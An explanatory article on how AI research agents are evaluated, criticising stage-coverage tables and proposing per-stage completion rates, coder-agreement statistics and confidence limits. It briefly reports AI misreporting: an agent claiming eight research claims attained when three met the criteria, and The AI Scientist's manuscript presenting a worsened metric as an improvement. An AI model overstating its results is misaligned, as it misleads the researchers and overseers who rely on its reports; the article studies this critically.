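# Evaluating whether AI research agents complete the stages of a scientific workflow, and how stage-coverage tables mislead

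## Research agents, workflow stages and coverage tables

A research agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps of scientific research. It may search for papers, write and run code, read the results and draft a manuscript. Many research agents work on machine learning because experiments in that field are usually programs, which can run from start to finish without a laboratory.

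The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent only if it, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one part of the research. A scientist who asks a chatbot for ten ideas, picks one and then asks for code has not used an agent in this sense, because she chose each step herself.

A language model on its own only generates text from text. Other software has to give it a prompt, carry out the action it proposes, return the result and repeat the cycle. This software is called a scaffold, though many engineers call it a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists other jobs it does, including storing the state of the work, recovering from failures and deciding when to stop. Some writers use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run starts, such as instructions and tool definitions,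 and "harness" for the software that executes the run. But according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), that software keeps rebuilding the instructions and tools during the run, so the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

### One run of The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university groups, is a convenient example because its developers documented it in detail. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) covers that version and a more independent successor. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in the 2024 runs, so the order of the steps is more useful here than the scores, which are out of date.

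For each run of the first version, people supply the starting material: a small working program that trains a model on a standard task, a plotting script, a blank paper template and one or two seed ideas. The scaffold then prompts the language model for new ideas, one after another. Each idea comes with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for how interesting, novel and feasible it is. To check novelty, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas too close to existing work.

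In one run, the sixth idea concerned diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. The plan was to split the denoising network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and to learn how much weight to give each. The model that proposed the idea rated it 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty.

A coding assistant named Aider then edits the supplied program and runs up to five experiments in turn. If one crashes, the scaffold sends the error message back to Aider, which may try again up to four times. After each experiment, the model writes notes in a journal and revises the plan. It then edits the plotting script to produce figures, fills in the paper template section by section from the notes and figures, and searches for papers to cite. For the two-branch idea, this process produced an 11-page manuscript. A separate reviewing program,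 also a language model, read the manuscript's text under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It gave an overall score of 5 and the decision "Reject".

Lu and colleagues then compared the manuscript with the logs. The main numerical results matched exactly, but some other statements were wrong. The manuscript named the wrong type of graphics processor, though the system had no way of knowing which type the run had used. It also reported a 3.3% improvement on one dataset where the error measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. The code for the local branch contained a subtle mistake, which the automated review only partly caught.

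The later version writes its own starting program and tries many variants of an experiment in parallel, marking those that crash as buggy. At the end of each phase, a language model picks the most promising variant to build on. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that one manuscript from this version scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

### The five stages and what each leaves behind

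Papers divide a research run into stages in different ways. *LLM4SR* (2025) has four parts, the last of which is peer review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) has a separate stage for tables and figures. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) uses six stages, but none for checking the results. The five stages in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) suit measurement better because validation is a separate stage, so readers can see when an agent skips it.

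A reviewer can ask what each stage takes in, what it produces, and which artifact would show that it happened. An artifact is a file that a run produces and a reviewer can inspect.

| Stage | Goes in | Comes out | Artifact that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature grounding | A topic and access to papers | Findings from earlier work, tied to their sources | Search log; notes linking each finding to a passage |
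| Hypothesis generation | Those findings | A testable hypothesis and a plan | Plan saved before the first experiment, with the ideas it beat |
| Experimentation | The plan, data, computing time | Measurements | Code, run logs, random seeds, raw result files |
| Validation | The measurements and the code | A decision to keep, revise or reject | Reruns, baseline comparisons, a record of what the agent dropped and why |
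| Reporting | The results that survived | A manuscript | Manuscript whose numbers and figures trace back to result files |

Applying these rows still takes a lot of judgment, as The AI Scientist shows. Its first version searches the literature to check whether an idea is novel and later to find citations. Long (2026), in *AI-Supervisor*, objects that this is not a systematic survey, and the two-branch manuscript cited only nine works. A strict reader would count this as a novelty check and mark literature grounding as not done, while a lenient reader would credit the system with completing the stage.

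The most important fact about a hypothesis is when the agent wrote it. An agent that writes its hypothesis after seeing the results can fit the hypothesis to them, and the manuscript will look the same either way. Only a plan dated before the results can show that the hypothesis came first.

Experimentation produces the most detailed records of any stage. In the later version of The AI Scientist, the journal stores the code, the plan, the measurements and any error messages for every variant the system tried. But outsiders can't always see such files. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 had released their code and only nine had released random seeds or execution traces. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices so that a run can be repeated.) A reviewer needs the traces to see what the agent actually ran, because the code shows only what it could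 have run.

Validation is the easiest stage to credit by mistake. *AutoResearch AI* treats it as reruns, comparisons and criticism that can reject a weak result before it reaches a manuscript. The automated review in The AI Scientist falls short of this, though it resembles validation, because it happens after the writing and examines only the manuscript. The later version's reruns with new random seeds come closer, since they can show that a result was due to chance.

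Claims in a report need to be traceable to files. The two-branch manuscript names the wrong graphics processor, a minor example of a claim that no file supports.

### What coverage tables look like and who uses them

A stage-coverage table puts systems in rows and stages in columns. Here is one with three invented systems:

| System | Literature | Hypothesis | Experiment | Validation | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
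| Alder | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Birch | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Cedar | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The table makes Cedar look like a complete scientist and Birch like a specialist tool, but it doesn't show where the ticks come from. If Cedar's ticks come from its developers' description of its modules, and Birch's from a trial in which outside researchers reran every experiment, then Birch has the better evidence.

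Surveys use coverage tables to map a crowded field. Tie and colleagues mark 23 works against their six stages, where a mark means "explicit coverage" as judged from each paper's main contributions. Some of these works are not agents. DS-1000, for instance, is a set of data-science coding problems, and it covers a stage only by testing it.

Developers use coverage tables to compare their own system with its rivals. The table in *AI-Supervisor* has eight columns, with ticks in all eight for AI-Supervisor and in no more than two for any of the seven other systems. Several columns name features that the paper presents as its own contributions, such as a persistent "world model" of the research field, so the other systems were unlikely to get ticks there.

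Funders, officials and scientists wondering about their jobs may be tempted to count the ticks in a coverage table to judge how close research is to automation. *AutoResearch AI* warns against this because people mistake the breadth of a pipeline for autonomy. It classifies The AI Scientist, which runs from idea to manuscript, as "pipeline automation under human verification" because people still have to judge whether the output is valid and new. Published tables can also conflict with developers' descriptions of their own systems. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) enters "No" for integrated review in The AI Scientist, although its developers present automated review as part of the process.

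### Four things a tick may mean

In the experimentation column, an agent has *attempted* the stage if it writes and launches a training script, even if the script crashes within a minute. It has *completed* the stage if the script runs to the end and writes a results file. The stage has *passed* if the result also meets a criterion set beforehand, such as a rerun giving the same accuracy to within one percentage point. The work was *unaided* if nobody repaired the script, chose the dataset or picked this run out of ten.

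An agent must attempt a stage to complete it, and complete it to pass it. It can reach each of these three levels with or without help, which makes seven possible conditions when we include stages the agent never attempted. A coverage table that marks each stage with a tick or a blank can distinguish only two.

The 2024 results for The AI Scientist show how far apart the levels can be. Using the diffusion program and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system produced 51 ideas and judged 49 of them novel. Experiments ran successfully for 38 ideas, and all 38 became finished manuscripts. The original table calls these experiments "passed", but in the terms above they were only completed. The manuscripts' average review score was 3.82, compared with around 6 for papers accepted at NeurIPS. With the same scaffold and GPT-4o, 51 ideas yielded only 16 manuscripts, partly because that model struggled with the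 typesetting language. A tick for "The AI Scientist" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the system used.

An agent's report of its own success is an unreliable indicator of whether it passed. In one test in *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a system running GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had attained eight of the research claims set for it, but only three met the stated criteria.

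The grader in that test was an LLM judge, a language model that marks an agent's output against a rubric. Developers like such judges because they are fast and cheap; a review in the 2024 AI Scientist work cost at most 50 cents. But standards vary between judges, so "passed" means little unless the judge and the pass mark are named. Long cites Agent Laboratory, another research agent, whose papers got 6.1 out of 10 from automated reviewers and 3.8 from people. Reported scores for The AI Scientist also differ. For the diffusion program and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the earlier paper gave an average of 3.82, while Yamada and colleagues give 2.97, using a reviewer that ran on a newer model.

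"Unaided" is the hardest of the four to establish. People wrote the starting program and the seed ideas for the 2024 runs, so they contributed to the hypotheses even if they did not intervene in the experiments. This is a reason to record help separately for each stage. Selection counts as help too. Yamada and colleagues edited none of the manuscripts they sent to the workshop, but they chose one of them from 24 write-ups. They point out, fairly, that the system would have produced that manuscript anyway, though a person still decided which of the 24 the reviewers saw.

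Ding and colleagues found at least one point of human entry in 21 of their 24 systems. They ask what agents can do without human judgment, "and how would a reviewer know?" For a single cell of a coverage table, the question is what evidence would show that an agent completed the stage by itself. An artifact can show that the stage produced something. A standard set in advance, and a grader other than the agent, can show that the product was good enough. No artifact shows that the agent had no help, so establishing that requires a record of the whole run, complete enough that any human act would have appeared in it.

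## How coverage tables are compiled and why they disagree

People who compile coverage tables rarely have complete records of the systems' runs. They work mainly from published papers and sometimes from released code. They choose which systems to include, divide research into stages, read what the developers wrote, and decide whether to tick each cell. Careful compilers can disagree at every step, so the same system can look complete in one table and unfinished in another.

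### Choosing the systems

Ding and colleagues explain in detail how they chose their systems. They searched several archives of scientific papers for work from 2023 to June 2026, using twelve groups of search terms, and found 125 distinct records. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 35 works. Some of the 90 they rejected were about self-driving cars, which a search for "autonomous" also finds. They then read 26 of the 35 closely: 24 working systems, one study and one position paper.

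The 24 systems are a mixed group, and any percentage of them describes this particular mixture. SWE-agent edits code in software repositories, and ReviewAdvisor only writes peer reviews. CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020, is older than language-model agents, and Ding and colleagues added it by hand as a contrast. One row, labelled "E2E AI Research", appears to be the 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues on The AI Scientist. If so, the AI Scientist family fills three of the 24 rows.

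Compilers also differ in their aims. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists only seven systems, as background to its experiments on two of them. *AutoResearch AI* picks works that clarify or extend the idea of an automated workflow and does not try to be exhaustive.

These choices are reasonable, but they limit what a table can show about the whole field. Tie and colleagues conclude that most systems "excel at 2-3 stages". That figure depends partly on how many narrow tools they included. "Excel" also goes beyond their evidence, because their marks show which stages a system covers, not how well it performs them.

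### Dividing research into stages

The four surveys divide research into four, five, six and ten stages. The table below aligns these stages only approximately. For example, *AutoResearch AI* puts experiment planning in the same stage as the hypothesis, while Ding and colleagues give experiment design its own column.

| Part of the work | Luo and colleagues (4) | *AutoResearch AI* (5) | Tie and colleagues (6) | Ding and colleagues (10) |
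|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading earlier work | none | Literature and research grounding | Literature review | Literature review |
| Proposing what to test | Hypothesis generation | Hypothesis formation and planning | Idea generation | Ideation; hypothesis generation |
| Doing experiments | Experiment execution | Experimentation and tool use | Experimental preparation; experimental execution | Experiment design; coding; execution; analysis |
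| Checking | Peer review | Feedback, validation and review | none | Reviewing; closed-loop iteration |
| Writing up | Paper writing | Reporting and knowledge communication | Scientific writing; paper generation | Writing |

A program's score depends partly on how many columns a table gives to each kind of work. A program that only writes manuscripts from finished results would get one tick out of four under Luo and colleagues' scheme, two out of six under Tie and colleagues', and one out of ten under Ding and colleagues'. A program that only designs, runs and analyses experiments would get the same scores under the first two schemes but four out of ten under the third.

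Some columns also overlap. Tie and colleagues define paper generation as a stage that needs all the earlier stages to work together, so a mark there partly repeats the earlier marks. Luo and colleagues have no literature column, so a system could get full marks in their table without ever searching for a paper.

The stages that involve checking cause the most trouble. Even the validation stage in *AutoResearch AI* can include reviewer-style criticism. In the four-stage scheme, a program can carry out the peer review by reading only the manuscript. The ten-stage scheme's closest columns to checking are reviewing and closed-loop iteration, in which results feed back into the next step, and neither requires anyone to repeat an experiment. A system can therefore get a tick for every stage in these schemes even if nobody has checked any of its results.

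Even schemes with the same number of stages can differ. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten, but its stages continue past the manuscript to publication and maintaining the work afterwards. It places The AI Scientist mainly in phases 2 to 7, from hypothesis to manuscript. Converting that range to ticks would give six out of ten, whereas Ding and colleagues have nine.

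### The AI Scientist in two tables

The two versions of The AI Scientist show how these choices can change a ranking. Luo and colleagues give the first version four ticks out of four and the later version three, so the system appears to have lost a stage. Ding and colleagues give the first version nine out of ten and the later version all ten, so it appears to have gained one.

The next table sorts the ten columns used by Ding and colleagues under the four used by Luo and colleagues.

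| Stage | Luo and colleagues: first version | Luo and colleagues: later version | Matching columns in the ten-stage scheme | Ding and colleagues: first version | Ding and colleagues: later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | ✓ | ✓ | Ideation; hypothesis generation | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Experiment execution | ✓ | ✓ | Experiment design; coding; execution; analysis | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
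| Paper writing | ✓ | ✓ | Writing | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Peer review | ✓ | × | Reviewing | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| No equivalent | | | Literature review; closed-loop iteration | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The reversal depends on two cells. One is the hypothesis cell for the first version, which Ding and colleagues left unticked even though they credited that version with ideation. Their codebook, the list of definitions they worked from, describes the stage label only as "lifecycle stages the system executes autonomously". It has no rule for distinguishing an idea from a hypothesis, and their survey discusses both in a single chapter. The first version wrote an experimental plan for every idea, including the two-branch network, so another coder could easily have ticked the cell.

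The other cell, peer review in the later version, contains a cross, which Luo and colleagues define in their key as "not supported". Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that this version uses feedback from a model that can read images "in the review stage", and they name it among the systems whose workflow spans all four stages. Perhaps they count only a separate reviewer that scores the finished manuscript. If so, the key should define peer review that way, because the table now appears to contradict the text.

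Converting one scheme into the other removes most of the conflict. If a stage counts as covered when any of its matching columns has a tick, Ding and colleagues' entries give both versions four out of four. If every matching column needs a tick, the first version gets three and the later version four. Whether the later version ranks higher therefore depends on a rule for combining columns, which neither paper needed to state.

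Ding and colleagues also have a shorter table of representative systems, which reverses the order again. It lists five stages for the first version of The AI Scientist and only three for the later one. Jr. AI Scientist has two stages in the short table and eight in the full one. The short table seems to list only the most prominent stages. The two full listings in the appendix match in all 26 rows, so the appendix is the better source for citing stage counts.

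Sources also disagree about whether Agent Laboratory generates its own hypotheses. Luo and colleagues mark this stage as fully automated, although their key has a separate symbol for stages that depend on human feedback. But Beneventano and colleagues write that Agent Laboratory leaves the initial idea to the human researcher. Luo and colleagues themselves describe it as a tool that helps scientists carry out their research ideas, which is closer to Beneventano and colleagues' account than to full automation.

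Compilers could settle most of these cases by attaching a short note to each cell, citing the passage or file that supports the tick. This would be tedious, since the grid for Ding and colleagues' 26 entries has 260 cells. But without such notes, a reader who doubts a tick has to repeat the compiler's reading.

### What developers release

In their audit, Ding and colleagues filled in a stage grid and also recorded each system's level of autonomy, evaluation method, released artifacts, the points where people enter the process, any check for novelty, and whether the developers disclosed how they selected results. Where a paper didn't give this information, they wrote "n/d" ("not disclosed") instead of guessing.

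They then turned the audit into a checklist for reviewers. For each item, the table shows how many systems disclosed it and what evidence the checklist requires.

| Disclosure | Systems, out of 24 | Minimum evidence in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Points where people enter the process | 21 (88%) | A list of those points |
| Code | 20 (83%) | A repository that runs |
| How results were selected | 16 (67%) | The number of attempts and the selection rule |
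| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) | An artifact that allows a rerun |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) | The method and a check on a sample |

The checklist has three more items that Ding and colleagues propose but did not measure. Developers should report where their baselines came from and how much effort went into tuning them. Separate programs should produce and judge each claim. The hypotheses should carry a timestamp from before the experiments.

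Ding and colleagues overstate their results when they present the percentages as the share of systems that already meet each item. They recorded whether code was available but did not test whether it ran. Under their own checklist, a link to a repository counts only if the repository includes the environment, scripts and data needed to repeat the result.

Under a strict reading, the figure for seeds and traces shrinks even more, from nine of the 24 systems (38%) to at most two (8%). The checklist defines a trace as a seed together with a record of the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. Of the nine systems, only three released seeds, and only two, the first version of The AI Scientist and the "E2E AI Research" entry, released both seeds and traces.

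Novelty checks are also weaker than the table suggests. All nine were automated literature searches, and Ding and colleagues found no system whose novelty check had been independently validated.

The rate for seeds and traces remains low when unusual systems are excluded. It is 41% without the two systems that predate language-model agents and 42% among the 19 systems that do computational research. For 15 of the 24 systems, an outsider has no execution trace or seed to check a tick for experimentation against, and has to rely on the code or the developers' description.

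### How often coders agree

One coder read the 26 works and assigned all the labels. To test repeatability, a second coder labelled a random sample of ten systems without seeing the original labels. The two agreed on released artifacts for 90% of the systems, on novelty checks and selection disclosure for 60% each, and on the level of autonomy for 50%.

Ding and colleagues limited this test to the four dimensions they considered most subjective, which did not include stage coverage, so every tick in their grid rests on one person's reading. The disputed hypothesis cell suggests that judging stage coverage is more subjective than they expected.

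The test was also limited because the second coder read only abstracts. A disagreement might mean that the label was ambiguous or that the abstract omitted a fact stated in the full paper. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their autonomy labels as coarse. The sample was also so small that agreement on five of the ten systems is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

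The 90% agreement on artifacts is puzzling. Ding and colleagues say they needed the full texts because abstracts rarely mention released code or traces, yet someone reading abstracts got nearly the same answers. Guesswork could account for some of the agreement, because a coder who wrote "releases code" for all 24 systems without opening a paper would be right about 20 of them.

Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two people each tick 80 out of 100 cells at random, the chance that both tick a given cell is 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and the chance that both leave it blank is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They will therefore agree on about 68% of the cells.

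Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If our two coders agree on 80% of the cells, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), which is 0.375.

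The value is so low because the coders often disagreed about which cells to leave blank. Each left 20 cells blank, but only ten of those cells were blank for both, so when one coder decided that a system lacked a stage, the other disagreed half the time. Readers use a coverage table largely to find out what a system lacks, so the 80% hides the disagreement that matters most to them. If each coder had ticked only half the cells, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

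In Ding and colleagues' grid, 57% of the cells for the 24 working systems have ticks, so two coders ticking at that rate would agree by chance about 51% of the time. But people most want to compare the systems that claim to do nearly everything. Eight of the 24 have at least eight ticks each, with ticks in 72 of their 80 cells overall. Two coders ticking at that rate would agree by chance 82% of the time, so they could agree on 85% of those cells and still get a kappa of about 0.17.

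Correcting for chance agreement also makes some of the published figures look worse. If both coders had marked the selection of results as disclosed for two thirds of the systems, as in the full audit, they would have agreed by chance 56% of the time, and the reported 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.10. This is only an illustration, because the survey does not include the second coder's individual labels. The second coder, who read abstracts, probably found fewer disclosures, which would change the kappa.

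When almost every cell has a tick, a handful of disagreements can pull kappa close to zero, so it helps to also publish how many cells both coders ticked, how many both left blank, and how many they disputed. A high kappa doesn't mean the ticks are correct, because two coders who both believe a developer's exaggerated description will agree on ticks that are wrong.

### Authors who rate their own work

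In many coverage tables, the compiler has a stake in one of the rows. *ResearchFlow-Eval* introduces a benchmark for research agents and compares it with ten others in seven columns. Each cell has a tick, a triangle for partial coverage, or a cross. Only ResearchFlow-Eval has seven ticks. The next highest, PaperBench, MLR-Bench and ResearchClawBench, have four each.

ResearchFlow-Eval's lead depends heavily on which columns the table includes. The first four record whether a benchmark evaluates design and planning, running experiments, analysis and writing, and a full run from start to finish. MLR-Bench has ticks in all four, so a table with only those columns would show a tie. The remaining columns record whether a benchmark follows several claims in one run, takes its marking scheme from a published paper, and diagnoses repeated attempts. These are the features ResearchFlow-Eval was designed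 to provide.

The table has no column for the number of research projects in each benchmark. ResearchFlow-Eval would have compared poorly in such a column because it was tried on only one project, which involved decoding movement from brain recordings.

Ding and colleagues similarly grade their survey and five others on six properties, including whether a survey records the artifacts of each system and whether it offers a reporting standard. Their own survey gets the top grade for all six, and no other survey gets it for any. Long's table gives AI-Supervisor eight ticks out of eight. In all three tables, the authors' own entry is the only one with full marks.

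Three tables are too few to show how common this is, but the result is hardly surprising. Authors include such a table to show the gap their work fills, and they choose the columns after deciding what to build, so the comparison can be lopsided even if every cell is accurate.

Readers can test a table like this by crossing out the columns that repeat the paper's own list of contributions and counting again. Without its three special features, ResearchFlow-Eval ties with MLR-Bench, so its row of seven ticks is poor evidence that it is the better benchmark overall. Following several claims through one run is still worth measuring, and that column matters to readers who need it.

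### Coverage as a map

Beneventano and colleagues offer the best defence of coverage tables. They ask readers to treat their diagram of research phases "not as a ladder of increasing autonomy, but as a coordinate map". On this view, a system's position describes where it does its main work. A program that revises a draft in response to reviewers has a different job from one that runs experiments and makes different mistakes, so it is not a weaker version of the other. *AutoResearch AI* similarly defends its own table as a structural map of the field, and gives both versions of The AI Scientist the same label.

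This defence works well for someone choosing a tool. PaperOrchestra, for instance, turns idea summaries and experimental logs into a finished manuscript, with figures and a literature review. The AI Scientist also produces a manuscript, but runs the experiments itself. A researcher who already has results and a researcher who has only a topic need different systems, and they can use a coverage table to find the right one. The developers' own description is good evidence here, because they know what they designed.

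A table that credits Agent Laboratory with generating hypotheses will mislead a researcher who has only a topic, because the system expects the user to supply them. Beneventano and colleagues reduce this risk by recording how well documented each system is, from peer-reviewed papers at the top to informal announcements and demonstrations at the bottom. They include FARS, which its maker presents as covering everything from ideas to papers, but give it less weight because its public technical documentation is limited. They also record what each system produces and what could verify its main claims, since two systems that cover the same phases can differ in both.

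Once someone adds up the ticks, a coverage table can no longer be defended as just a description of each system's scope. A system that covers three phases gets half the score of one that covers six, even though the ticks only show that their scopes differ. The total also gives every column the same weight, whether it stands for a month of experiments or an afternoon of formatting.

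## Calculating how much of a workflow an agent completes

An agent that passes a stage once in twenty tries gets the same tick as one that passes it every time. Evaluators can measure the difference by running each agent many times, recording what happened at every stage each time, and calculating a rate for each of the four meanings of a tick.

### Rates and their denominators

| Rate | Runs counted | Out of |
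|---|---|---|
| Attempted | Runs in which the agent started the stage | All runs started |
| Completed | Runs that produced the stage's required output | All runs started |
| Passed | Runs whose output met the stated standard | All runs started |
| Passed unaided | Runs that passed with no human help in this stage or any earlier one | All runs started |
| Conditional pass rate | Runs that passed this stage and every earlier one | Runs that passed every earlier stage |
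| Whole-workflow rate | Runs that passed all five stages | All runs started |

"All runs started" includes the ones that crashed within a minute, and leaving them out can change a comparison. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent on ten topics under seven levels of human involvement, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. It reports the same 50% acceptance rate for a level in which people step in at three fixed checkpoints and one in which they help only after the experiments. But these percentages only make sense as shares of the valid papers: five of ten at the first level and three of six at the second. Out of the ten topics, the rates are 50% and 30%.

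The conditional pass rate measures how often an agent passes a stage when all the work before it was sound. These rates multiply to give the whole-workflow rate, because the numerator for each stage is the denominator for the next:

n₁/N × n₂/n₁ × n₃/n₂ × n₄/n₃ × n₅/n₄ = n₅/N

Here N is the number of runs started, and n₃, for example, is the number that passed all of the first three stages.

Multiplying the ordinary pass rates for each stage doesn't generally give the pass rate for the whole workflow. Suppose an agent passes each of five stages in 70% of its runs. If the same runs pass every stage, the whole-workflow rate is 70%. If failures at different stages are independent, it is about 17% (0.7⁵). If the failures are spread out so that every run has at least one, it is zero.

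In practice, failures tend to cluster. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured this for coding agents rather than research agents. It gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which extended one feature of a program over two to ten stages. The agents built on their own earlier code. Hidden tests checked each stage, and the agents didn't see the results. After passing a stage, agents got the new behaviour in the next stage right 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after failing one.

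### A worked example

Imagine an agent that attempts all five stages in each of 1,000 runs, with these conditional pass rates:

| Stage | Conditional pass rate | Runs that have passed everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Literature grounding | 0.9 | 900 |
| Hypothesis generation | 0.8 | 720 |
| Experimentation | 0.5 | 360 |
| Validation | 0.5 | 180 |
| Reporting | 0.8 | 144 |

This agent's whole-workflow rate is 0.144, so if every run ends in a manuscript, 856 of the 1,000 manuscripts rest on at least one failed stage. A coverage table would still give the agent five ticks out of five, and its mean stage rate of 0.70 would make it look like a decent but unreliable researcher.

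The stage rates still matter to someone who wants the agent for a single job, and they show developers where improvement would help most. Perfect literature grounding would raise the whole-workflow rate only to 0.16, while perfect experimentation would double it to 0.288.

Published results show similar gaps. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) cites scores on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems divided into smaller parts. Models solved 21.2% to 28.5% of the parts but only 1.5% to 7.7% of the complete problems. The paper recommends reporting partial credit together with end-to-end success. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents in real research workspaces, does this with 1,173 checklist items across seven stages. It reports the average share of items an agent passes per task and the share of tasks in which the agent passes every item.

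Multiplying the conditional rates gives the completion rate only for the set of runs in which they were measured. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents passed 62.7% of first stages and 70.1% of later stages when they had passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying these rates predicts 44% success on two-stage tasks, close to the actual 44.4%. For tasks with five or more stages, it predicts up to 15%, but agents succeeded in only 1.5% of runs, probably because the longer tasks were harder at every stage. Multiplying rates is therefore unreliable if some stages were measured on easy topics and others on hard ones.

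An agent can also pass every stage and still produce something that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues tested the complete feature separately at the end. Their figures imply that 205 of the 730 runs passed every stage and 208 passed the final test. These totals are close, but 11 runs passed every stage and failed the final test, while 14 passed it after failing an earlier stage. Research needs a similar check, because a paper whose parts each meet their own standard may not answer the question it started with.

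### Adding human help

Now suppose that people repair half of the failed experiments, and the evaluator counts the repaired ones as passes. The rate for experimentation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the repaired experiments do as well as the others in later stages, the whole-workflow rate becomes

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.216

This is half as high again as the agent's own rate of 0.144, although the agent is no better than before. The higher figure is still useful to a scientist who is willing to fix some code. An evaluator can give both, along with the work that made the difference:

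*Passed: 216 of 1,000 runs. Passed unaided: 144 of 1,000. Interventions: 180 repairs, all in experimentation.*

It took 180 repairs to get 72 more successful runs, because many of the repaired experiments led to failures later.

Once a run has received help, it has to count as aided at every later stage. Otherwise, if someone repairs an experiment and the agent then validates the results alone, that validation would count as unaided. In the example, 270 runs pass validation, but 90 of them depend on a repaired experiment, so 180 have passed unaided up to that point.

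The calculation is easy here because people stepped in only after a failure, so we know what the agent would have done alone. When people help earlier, for example by improving the plan, the evaluator needs separate runs with no help to tell whether the agent would have succeeded without them. Liu and colleagues ran their ten topics both ways. The agent produced two acceptable papers when nobody intervened during the runs, and seven when people helped at up to six decision points.

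Li and colleagues propose a formula for the rate of unaided work. A run scores 1 if the agent completes the workflow with no mandatory human gates (points where it can't continue until a person acts) and 0 otherwise. The rate is the average score over all runs. This measure is more lenient than "passed unaided" in two ways. Setting the initial constraints doesn't count as a gate, and the work only has to be complete, because Li and colleagues treat autonomy and competence as separate questions.

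### What the share is a share of

A claim that an agent "does 90% of the research" could refer to stages, steps, hours, decisions or scientific claims, and the percentage can vary widely depending on which is counted. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, an agent that only ran the experiments would cover one of the seven stages (14%), 48 of the 72 budgeted hours (67%) and half of the overall score. The GPT-5.6 Sol run described earlier went through all seven stages but established three of ten scientific claims.

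Steps are the easiest unit to inflate, because the developer decides how many there are. AutoResearchClaw has 23, but its developers also tried versions with 12 and with more than 30. *Work Agents* (2026) separates the stages of the work a user delegates from the stages added to organise the system. Anthropic's Research system, for instance, has a separate stage for attaching citations, but a user who asked for a sourced answer would be equally happy with a system that found and cited its sources in a single stage.

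An agent can also do most of the steps in a workflow without doing the most important ones. When people step in at three of AutoResearchClaw's 23 steps (screening the literature, designing the experiment and reviewing the final quality), the agent still does the other 20, or 87%, alone. Human input at those three steps raised the number of acceptable papers from two to five.

Counting decisions has the same problem. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in one research programme. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results, so it made nearly all the decisions. But when progress stalled, people amended the brief to favour structural changes over tuning settings. This one decision didn't prescribe a particular idea, but it affected everything the agent tried afterwards. Li and colleagues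 partly address the problem by dividing the number of human gates by the number of *consequential* decisions. Someone still has to judge which decisions are consequential, preferably before seeing how the run turned out.

Counting the hours an agent runs unattended can leave out work that people did before and after the run. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes this point about automated laboratories, where people may build the apparatus, develop the protocol and confirm the results by hand. A robot that runs unattended for a week may have needed months of preparation.

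The mean stage rate also depends on how the stages are weighted. With equal weights, it is 0.70 in the worked example. If experimentation counts for 40%, validation for 30% and the other stages for 10% each, it falls to 0.60. If literature grounding and reporting count for 30% each, hypothesis generation for 20% and the other two for 10% each, it rises to 0.77. The whole-workflow rate stays at 0.144 because it doesn't use weights. Evaluators who publish a weighted score should also publish the stage rates, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

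### How little a few runs can show

Suppose an agent completes ten runs and nobody has to intervene in any of them. The true intervention rate could still be as high as 26%. If each run has a 26% chance of needing help, the chance that ten in a row need none is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. In general, after n runs without an intervention, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 45% for five runs. An evaluator needs 29 runs without an intervention to bring the limit below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

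The same calculation applies to perfect scores. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five runs of a system in which the agent chose its own question, did the study and wrote the paper. All five runs produced a complete, revised paper, and the logs record no research advice from people. The true completion rate could still be as low as 55%.

Fujimura is unusually open about the runs and discloses a deviation from the plan, which was to exclude a pilot run and count the next five. After seeing the results of three of these, Fujimura decided to count the pilot too and skip the last planned run. The formula is valid only if nobody chooses which runs to count after seeing the results, so it is safer to leave out the pilot. That leaves four successes in four runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%.

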